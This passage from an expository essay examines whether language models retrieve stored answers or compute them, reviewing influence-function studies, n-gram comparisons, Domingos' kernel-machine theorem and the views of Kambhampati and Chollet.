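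Even this would not count as planning in Kambhampati's sense, which requires the system to establish that its plan is correct. Maar and colleagues don't claim that their models do this. They describe rhyming as a task that needs only the simple, heuristic planning people use when they speak.

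## Tracing answers back to training documents

The retrieval view is a claim about where a model's answers come from. Circuit studies show how a language model processes a prompt, but not which training documents gave it that ability. Other researchers have estimated which documents an answer depends on. Their estimates are the most direct evidence on the retrieval view, because each version of it predicts different documents. If a model recalls a stored answer, its output should depend mostly on documents that contain the answer. If it fills in a template, its output should depend on documents that show the same steps with other numbers, and similar questions should share those documents.

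### How influence functions work

The obvious test is to remove one document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $f(\theta)$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The model's loss on the document is $L(z,\theta)$. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, points in the direction that raises this loss fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse allows large weight changes in directions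 that barely affect the average loss, and only small ones in directions that would raise it a lot. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ then converts the change in the weights into a change in $f$.

Suppose a model has a single weight, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 2, 4 and 6. If the loss is half the squared distance, the weight settles at 4. The gradient for the number 6 is 4 − 6 = −2 and the curvature is 1, so the influence of 6 on the weight is 2. A second copy of 6 would make the dataset a third larger, so the formula predicts that the weight would rise by a third of 2, to about 4.67. Training on 2, 4, 6 and 6 gives 4.5. The formula is exact only for tiny changes, and adding one document to millions is a much smaller change than adding one number to three.

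The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, which makes it too large to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the method practical with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from much smaller matrices. They also included only the weights in the MLP layers.

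The formula also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, which never happens with language models. The scores therefore estimate how the model would change if it had to fit the document better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they are. Grosse and colleagues expect these scores to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. The scores could easily miss a change like the one in the modular addition network, from a memorized list to an algorithm.

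### Influence becomes more abstract in larger models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use influence functions on large language models. They compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the influential passages for small models mostly shared words with the question, while those for large models shared its subject or method.

One question was how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, one of the most influential passages came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest, the top two passages solved a trigonometry problem and worked out the average number of friends in a small group. Another prompt contained a search algorithm whose variables had been renamed A, B, C and D. The influential passages for the smallest model repeated those letters, while one of the top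 passages for the largest model was the same algorithm in another programming language, with ordinary variable names. When the same questions were in Korean or Turkish, English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers, but their influence grew with model size.

The researchers found no clear cases of copying in ordinary answers. To check that the method could detect copying, they gave the models the openings of famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address, and the most influential passages always contained the text itself. For other answers, many passages shared the influence. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12 to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question.

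One result fits approximate retrieval well. When a model completed "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", the influential passages mentioned the office before the name. Passages that stated the same fact in the reverse order had almost no influence. The models seem to have learned which words follow which, rather than a fact they could use in either direction.

### Procedures for reasoning, answers for facts

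Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare reasoning with factual recall. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' training data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the 7B model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and measured the training documents' influence on the whole written solution, including the intermediate steps.

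They then correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning question strongly predicted its influence on others of the same kind. The correlations were strongest for slope questions in the 35B model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most pairs of questions from different reasoning tasks. To check whether similar wording explained the correlations, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation still seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

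For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for the answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted cases where the individual steps appeared in different documents.

| Found among the most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | 7.4% of questions | 0% of questions |
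| Method for calculating a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 questions | 20 of 20 questions |

The researchers found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500, so these results were in the sample but did not rank highly. They found only three such results for the slope and equation questions, whose answers might have been missing from the sample. The absence of answers from the top 500 is therefore much weaker evidence for those tasks.

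The documents that gave a method for slopes were a mix of mathematics and code. One was a short JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Code was common among the top documents for all the reasoning tasks. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as in a random sample, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the solutions less likely, so the result does not show that more code always helps.

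Ruis and colleagues also found that each document usually had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. They conclude that the models combine procedures from many documents in a way "unlike retrieval".

They acknowledge that the models may instead depend on rare documents that happened not to be in the sample. They consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the top documents were clearly relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which could have taught the models how to set out a solution.

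### Stored answers or stored templates

If the scores are right, these results are strong evidence that the models did not retrieve stored answers to the arithmetic questions. They are also evidence against nearest-neighbour matching, since the same documents influenced answers to questions with different numbers. But the top documents for questions about slopes and equations often used numbers similar to those in the question, so such matching may still contribute.

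The results fit template retrieval much better than the phrase "unlike retrieval" suggests. The formula for a slope is

$$\frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1},$$

which is a pattern with four gaps. For the points (1, 2) and (4, 11), it gives 9/3, or 3. A model that had stored this formula and filled in the coordinates would depend on documents containing the formula, and would depend on the same ones for every pair of points. Linear equations are even Chollet's own example of a memorized template. As with the equation 37x + 118 = 1265, the scores don't show whether the model then calculates 11 − 2 or looks it up.

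A stricter test would be to remove every document that shows how to solve linear equations, retrain the model, and see whether it can still work out a method from the four basic operations. Chollet said language models could not do this. None of the studies here included this test.

### Do the scores pick out the right documents?

These findings depend on the influence scores being accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a model's weights can change without changing its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues checked their own method by removing influential documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Its accuracy fell more than when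 they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the scores for fine-tuning data, but the main study used pretraining data.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested influence functions on pretraining data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus and on a version without certain sentences. To test the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed the sentences that named both places. If only the model trained on the full corpus got the fact right, it had presumably learned it from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences near the top.

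On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest, but their share of the ten top-ranked sentences varied widely. With the best of three approximations, it was 86% for a rule about "there" (English allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars") and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the right sentences for reflexive pronouns every time. For facts, the share was 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant. In the models trained on Wikipedia, with an approximation close to the one used on the Command R models, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only one of the two things the fact connected.

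This weakens the 2024 reading in two ways. A document with the slope formula may have ranked high for some other reason, such as its layout or the coordinates in it. Also, if influence functions often miss the sentences that state a fact, they may miss documents that contain the answer to a sum. Finding no such documents near the top is then weaker evidence that the model didn't use them. For the same reason, the figures of 55% and 30% may understate how often factual answers depended on documents that contained them. But the models in this test were far smaller than Command R, and the scores may work differently in larger models.

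The other study is more favourable. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how models with 67 million parameters learn 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the rule and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the model without those sentences.

Removing the sentences for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 points of grammar and all five models tested, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on the targeted point fell by a median of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 on the others.

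The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. One test was whether a model preferred "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same link between subject and pronoun but a simpler subject. For the 11 grammar rules where the researchers could measure structural matches, the influential sentences met the rule's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

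The two studies are compatible, because Dai and colleagues tested large groups of sentences and Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top ten. Influence functions seem fairly good at finding the kind of text a model learned from, but unreliable at identifying particular documents. The main 2024 finding, that questions of one type depend on overlapping sets of documents, is therefore more reliable than the lists of top documents, because it concerns large numbers of documents. But results about grammar may not apply to arithmetic, and no one has confirmed the finding for reasoning by retraining a model without the procedural documents.

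### Changing how induction heads form

Researchers can also trace a mechanism inside the network back to its training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced $f$ in the influence formula with a measure of how well a given attention head performs its function. They applied this to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Induction heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

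They then repeated the part of training in which these heads form. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the training samples, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating such samples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had hardly any effect. The models' in-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which supports the link Olsson and colleagues proposed. The experiment also shows that influence scores can detect the formation of at least one simple circuit.

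The most influential samples varied in content but were highly repetitive. They included XML files, mathematical markup, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Chen and colleagues confirmed the effect of repetition by using short programs to generate repetitive text and adding it to the training data. This raised the heads' scores by about 10 to 16% when the patterns came from the smallest model's influential samples.

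No particular set of documents was essential. The heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated the influential samples. They kept developing even when the model did not learn from 95% of the samples during that period. Copying helps predict so many kinds of text that a model can learn it from almost any large sample. This makes it hard to say which documents the mechanism came from, and the same may be true of other very general procedures.

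### How far word statistics predict a model's output

A simpler approach is to count word sequences in the training text and see how well the counts predict what a model does. This is a fairly direct test of Kambhampati's comparison between language models and n-gram models.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that look at up to seven preceding tokens and keep, ignore or generalize each one. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in training. Another ignores "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word at all, and then "dog". Each rule gives a probability for every possible next token $t$. For the last one, it is

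$$R(t) = \frac{\text{number of times “the [any word] dog } t\text{” occurs}}{\text{number of times “the [any word] dog” occurs with any next token}}.$$

For each token in new text, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. In a model trained on simple children's stories, the rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. Agreement on the stories depended heavily on how much context the rules could use:

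| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules | 30.0% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Always the longest exact match | 30.0% | 42.5% | 48.7% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

The top row makes the models look more like n-gram models than they are. With seven tokens of context, there were 378 rules, and Nguyen chose among them after seeing the model's prediction. Predicting the model's output would require knowing beforehand which rule to use, and the study doesn't explain how the network selects one. The bottom row is a fairer test because it uses one fixed method, which matched the model only a little over half the time. Nguyen says the rules describe the models' behaviour but don't explain it, and thinks the leading models clearly go well beyond them.

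During training, the predictions of these small models also first became more like those of the rules with short contexts, which use the simplest statistics. They then moved away from those rules and closer to the ones with long contexts.

Counts can also show which tasks depend most on the content of the training text. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired phrases from questions with related phrases from their answers and counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document. They then checked whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answers whose pairs appeared more often.

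For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, and fell as models grew. For translation and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was not statistically significant. In translation, larger models also produced more pairs of phrases that never appeared together in training. A separate gradient-based estimate of influence gave a similar order, with training documents mattering most for trivia, less for MMLU and least for translation.

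This agrees with the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between facts and reasoning, but the evidence about mathematics is weak. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of this correlation, so a model that guesses at random would count as generalizing. The Pythia models got less than 5% of the GSM8K problems right, so their low correlation may reflect failure more than reasoning. The Command R models could at least do the mathematics that Ruis and colleagues traced.

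## Whether a procedure learned from examples still counts as retrieval

Everything researchers have found inside these networks came from training. A defender of the retrieval view can therefore accept all of it, including the rotations, the Othello board and the step through Texas, and still argue that the network learned each procedure from examples and now merely retrieves it. Finding another mechanism can't answer this argument, because it will have come from training too.

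### Compiling reasoning into retrieval

Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, give the most detailed version of the reply. They argue that training models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write long intermediate text before they answer, amounts to "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval".

Kambhampati and colleagues start from an old AI design called generate-and-test, in which one program proposes answers and another checks them. In R1's training, the language model writes several solutions to a problem, an automatic checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. After many rounds, the model needs fewer attempts to reach a right answer, because it now does some of the checker's filtering as it generates answers. The researchers connect this with a saying attributed to the AI pioneer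 Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test into the generator.

The loop works only if the model already gets some answers right. If it succeeds on 10% of multiplications of a certain length, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one right in 20 attempts, which gives the checker a correct answer to reward. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of longer multiplications, the chance is 2%, and training has very few correct answers to learn from. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, a model trained on problems of one size soon stops making good guesses at larger sizes, so the loop has to run again for each new range.

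In their tests, o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocks World problems and R1 solved 97%. When the objects and actions were renamed, the scores fell to 52.8% and 42.6%. None of the earlier models reached 1% on the renamed problems, but the new models' scores still depended heavily on the wording. The new models also did worse on larger problems and confidently offered plans for problems that had no solution.

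"Compiling" is a surprising word for this, because a compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run directly, and the result still computes. Training might turn the checker's verdicts into a stock of answers or into a working procedure, and the loop alone doesn't show which. Failure on larger problems is better evidence for a stock of answers, but an imperfect procedure would fail on them too. A procedure that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves write that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

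### A theorem about every trained network

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offered a mathematical argument that seems to favour the retrieval view. It concerns kernel machines, which keep their training examples and answer a query by comparing it with each of them:

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b.$$

Here $x$ is the query, $x_i$ is a training example, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar the two are. The number $a_i$ sets how much each example counts, and $b$ is a constant. The formula is a refined version of nearest-neighbour matching. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a network of any architecture can be written this way if it is trained by gradient descent in very small steps.

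The similarity measure in the theorem is the path kernel:

$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x')\, dt.$$

The gradient $\nabla_w y(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. The product of two gradients is large when the same changes in the weights push both outputs in the same direction, and the integral adds up these products over training. Two inputs therefore count as similar if training on one tended to change the output for the other. The proof uses the fact that each training step shifts the output for $x$ as it adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the examples. The final output is the untrained network's output plus all these shifts, each of which came from particular examples.

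Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. If he is right, the network that adds by rotation is only comparing each sum with the sums it was trained on.

The theorem is much weaker than this conclusion. In an ordinary kernel machine, $a_i$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. In the theorem they change with the query, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence "difficult to interpret" and restate the result so that each moment of training stays separate. For squared error, their version is

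$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \int \big(\hat y_n(t) - y_n\big)\, K_t(x, x_n)\, dt,$$

where $y_0(x)$ is the untrained network's output, $N$ is the number of examples, $\hat y_n(t)$ is the network's answer to example $n$ at time $t$, $y_n$ is the right answer, and $K_t$ is the similarity at that time.

A model with a single weight shows how little this rules out. Suppose the model is $y = wx$, with $w$ starting at 0, and its only training example has input 2 and output 6. The gradient of $wx$ with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the similarity between the query 5 and the example 2 is 5 × 2 = 10 throughout training. The model's answer to the example starts 6 too low, and this shortfall shrinks to zero as $w$ rises to 3. Added up over training, the shortfall comes to 1.5, so the formula gives 10 × 1.5 = 15. It is exactly right to say that the model has compared 5 with a stored example, and also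 that it has learned to multiply by 3. It would also answer 3,000 for 1,000, far from its only example, because its design only lets it multiply by a fixed number.

Training also produces the similarity measure. The user of an ordinary kernel machine usually chooses the kernel in advance, but the path kernel depends on the weights at every stage of training, and therefore on all the other examples. Nobody can calculate it without training the network. Domingos points out that it can treat distant inputs as similar, such as those at different peaks of a sine wave. A network that places numbers on circles could likewise treat 112 and 0 as neighbours. In that case, the network still does the computation that proponents of the retrieval view deny, as part of measuring similarity.

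Above all, the theorem doesn't distinguish between networks that memorize and networks that calculate. If it applies to the modular addition network, it applies both before and after the network switched from memorizing sums to using rotations. The formula also doesn't attribute that switch entirely to comparisons with examples, because weight decay pushed the network to switch, and its effect is included in $b$.

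The proof also has limits. Courtois and colleagues extend it to steps of realistic size, but with an error that grows with the squares of the step sizes. Domingos leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent, which most people use in practice. In Courtois and colleagues' experiments, networks solved some simple tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, they failed when the shapes were too unlike those in training. These failures show that kernel-like limits are real, but the theorem also applies to the tasks the networks solved.

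Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a network can have more than one correct description, just as biologists can describe an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them. The kernel formula and a description of the circuit can therefore both be true. The formula suits questions about which examples shaped an answer, much like the influence functions that Ruis and colleagues used, while the circuit description suits questions about what will happen if someone changes an internal value.

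### Broad and narrow retrieval

If people call a procedure retrieval just because it was learned from examples, the word excludes nothing that a trained system could do. A learned algorithm for exact addition would count, and so would a learned method for proving theorems. A pocket calculator and a network could carry out the same steps, but only the network would be retrieving, because it learned the steps from examples while engineers designed the calculator's circuits. This use of the word describes where a procedure came from, but the original dispute was about what happens when a model answers.

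If "retrieval" means only recalling answers, matching a question to similar ones or filling a template without computing what goes in it, the view makes predictions that can be tested, and some have failed. A network that matched sums to stored sums should still have answered its training questions after researchers deleted its five frequencies, but it did not. Networks that only recalled the functions they had trained on should have done badly on new ones, but those trained on many functions did well. Other predictions have held up. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has memorized the last digit of 6 + 9. A defender can account for each failure by broadening the definition of retrieval, but the view then no longer makes these predictions.

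In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of inputs and outputs. It could give the same replies as a thoughtful person, so we can't tell whether a system is thinking from its replies alone, without knowing how it produces them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this machine as the extreme case of the view that language models only match patterns.

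Real systems have limited storage, so their behaviour can rule out some lookup tables. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no network could store the sum of each pair. A network that reliably adds such numbers must get the sums some other way, though it might still be using a collection of local rules.

### Four places to draw the line

The narrow reading needs a boundary between retrieving an answer and working it out. The table applies four possible tests for that boundary to a lookup table for modular sums, the modular addition network and a schoolchild doing long division.

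| Test | Lookup table | Modular addition network | Schoolchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the method compact for the inputs it covers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do internal edits produce the right new answer? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Does it succeed outside its training range? | No | With new pairs, not new numbers | Yes, with more slips |
| Does it build new procedures as it runs? | No | No | No |

**Compactness.** A table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. Representing each number by two coordinates on each of five circles takes only 1,130 values, plus the mechanism that combines them. Doubling the modulus quadruples the table but only doubles the number of coordinates. The number of weights in the network doesn't measure this difference, because it was the same when the network was memorizing. Measures of complexity such as description length are more useful, and Beckmann and Queloz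 cite work in which these typically fall when a network moves from memorizing to generalizing. But compactness is a matter of degree, and some knowledge, such as the street map of Manhattan, has no short form.

**Internal edits.** To divide 952 by 7, a child divides 9 by 7 and gets 1, with 2 left over. The next steps are 25 ÷ 7, which is 3 with 4 left over, and 42 ÷ 7, which is 6, so the answer is 136. If someone secretly changes the first remainder from 2 to 3, the child continues with 35 ÷ 7 and gets 150, remainder 2. This is the right answer for 1,052, the number the altered remainder implies.

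One way to test whether a network does more than look up answers is to change an intermediate value and check whether the answer changes to match. A table of sums has no intermediate value to change. In the modular addition network, moving one of the numbers three places around every circle should raise the answer by three. Nanda and colleagues showed through ablations that the network depends on the circles, but they did not try this edit. Two lookup tables in sequence, such as one from cities to states and one from states to capitals, would also pass the test, so passing can show that a system works in steps but not how it carries out each one.

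**Success outside the training range** is the test closest to Kambhampati's argument about larger problems. A child who has practised on three-digit numbers can divide a nine-digit one by repeating the same steps. Whether the modular addition network passes depends on whether "training range" means the pairs of numbers it trained on or the individual numbers. The same problem arises often because nearly every question is familiar in some respects and new in others. Failure is also ambiguous, since a child who knows the procedure may still lose their place halfway through a long division. Similarly, the taxi network trained on random walks made illegal moves even though the right position was usually still present in its activations.

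**New procedures.** The child in this example only follows the method taught in class, and so fails this test. A child who worked out alone that division can be done by repeated subtraction would pass. This test matters most to Chollet, who originally claimed that models cannot synthesize a new program for themselves. By this standard, ordinary long division is retrieval, even though the child works out every digit. That use of the word is consistent, but it means a system can rely entirely on retrieval and still compute all its answers.

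### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz avoid a single boundary by separating three kinds of understanding, each of which consists in grasping connections.

In *conceptual* understanding, one internal feature connects many descriptions of the same thing. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was active for pictures of the bridge and for mentions of it in several languages. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding links such features to represent facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks a changing situation, as OthelloGPT does. In *principled* understanding, one procedure replaces many separate facts. The main example is the modular addition network.

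In Beckmann and Queloz's scheme, retrieval can count as understanding. They treat the fact about Marie Curie, which is a stored link, as a form of understanding. They also hold that a stored program template can embody a real grasp of structure, which they call *crystallized* understanding. *Fluid* understanding, by contrast, means discovering a new principle on the spot, and they largely agree with critics such as Chollet that language models are weak at it. They disagree with these critics about how much credit the stored procedures deserve. Someone with a more demanding idea of understanding could accept all the mechanisms and still deny that they amount to understanding.

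How these mechanisms combine matters more for the retrieval dispute. They argue that a language model contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, with little central control. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of sports in general, while the name raises the probability of basketball.

Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly. Cruder mechanisms, which responded to what the sentences were about, could override it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument that apples are fruits than a valid argument that they are institutions. People are prone to much the same error. So even when a model contains an algorithm, its answer may not have come from it, and the balance between retrieval and computation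 can differ from one question to the next.

### The comparison with human learning

A procedure doesn't count as retrieval just because it came from training. The schoolchild also learned from examples, and a teacher marked the child's answers much as the checker marked R1's. If that history made a procedure retrieval, the child would be retrieving too, but most people would say the child has learned to divide.

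The comparison doesn't show that models learn or reason as children do. A child usually hears the rule stated and needs far fewer examples than a language model. The child can also check 136 by multiplying it by 7, and look for the mistake if the result is wrong. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts and on competing mental processes, but they argue that people can override these and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They see no such striving for simplicity in language models. Weight decay pushed the modular addition network toward simplicity, but large models have room to keep shortcuts alongside better mechanisms.

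### What Chollet and Kambhampati say now

Chollet's position has shifted since the 2024 statement about templates. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a January 2025 post in which Chollet wrote that a system that passes the first ARC-AGI test has "something that isn't pure memorized skill". In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credited reasoning models with some fluid intelligence but argued that their performance still depended on how well their training covered the subject. As evidence, they noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material.

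Their report also describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that fits the retrieval view badly. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, yet it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. Apart from what its designers built into the architecture, it had nothing stored to retrieve, so it must have built its solutions as it ran. This shows that gradient descent can produce a new procedure from a handful of examples, though CompressARC is not a language model. Under the broad reading, producing a procedure this way would still count as retrieval.

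In March 2026, at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet again described current models as "reliant on memorization and retrieval". According to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that they held more knowledge than a person but had very little ability to recombine it when they met something new. Later results undercut this view. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, so the low scores had partly reflected the loss of that reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition for systems that run offline was 91.25%,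 up from 24.03% a year earlier.

Chollet and colleagues also suggest that a chain of written reasoning can be seen as a program in ordinary language. By that description, a model that writes a new chain for an unfamiliar game is constructing a program at run time, which Chollet had said language models could not do on their own. Whether a model can do this in a single forward pass remains open.

Mathematics provides similar evidence. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though human researchers still supply the initial strategies (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Language models had earlier constructed the first non-sofic group, solving what Gowers describes as one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). No training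 text contained either solution, so the claim that models cannot construct anything new is false unless it means something much narrower.

Kambhampati has changed his view less. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he still calls what reasoning models do approximate retrieval, and places it "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written reasoning makes a useful continuation more likely, much as muttering can jog a person's memory, and its meaning may hardly matter. His group found that replacing correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses another set of critical results, from Apple, as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

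The experiment with irrelevant text is good evidence that the text need not record how a model reached its answer, but weak evidence that the model retrieved the answer, because the computation may take place in the activations. Quanta Magazine also mentions a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of written reasoning. Dots contain no hints that could help the model retrieve an answer, so the more natural explanation is that they allowed it to do more computation.

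A position "in the middle" is hard to refute by pointing to a single mechanism. But Kambhampati also says that models usually haven't learned the algorithm behind a task and have an "inference horizon", a limit on how far their training lets them follow the algorithm's steps. Newer models can follow the steps further. If a model trained only on short problems of some kind then solved far longer ones without outside software, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the algorithm.
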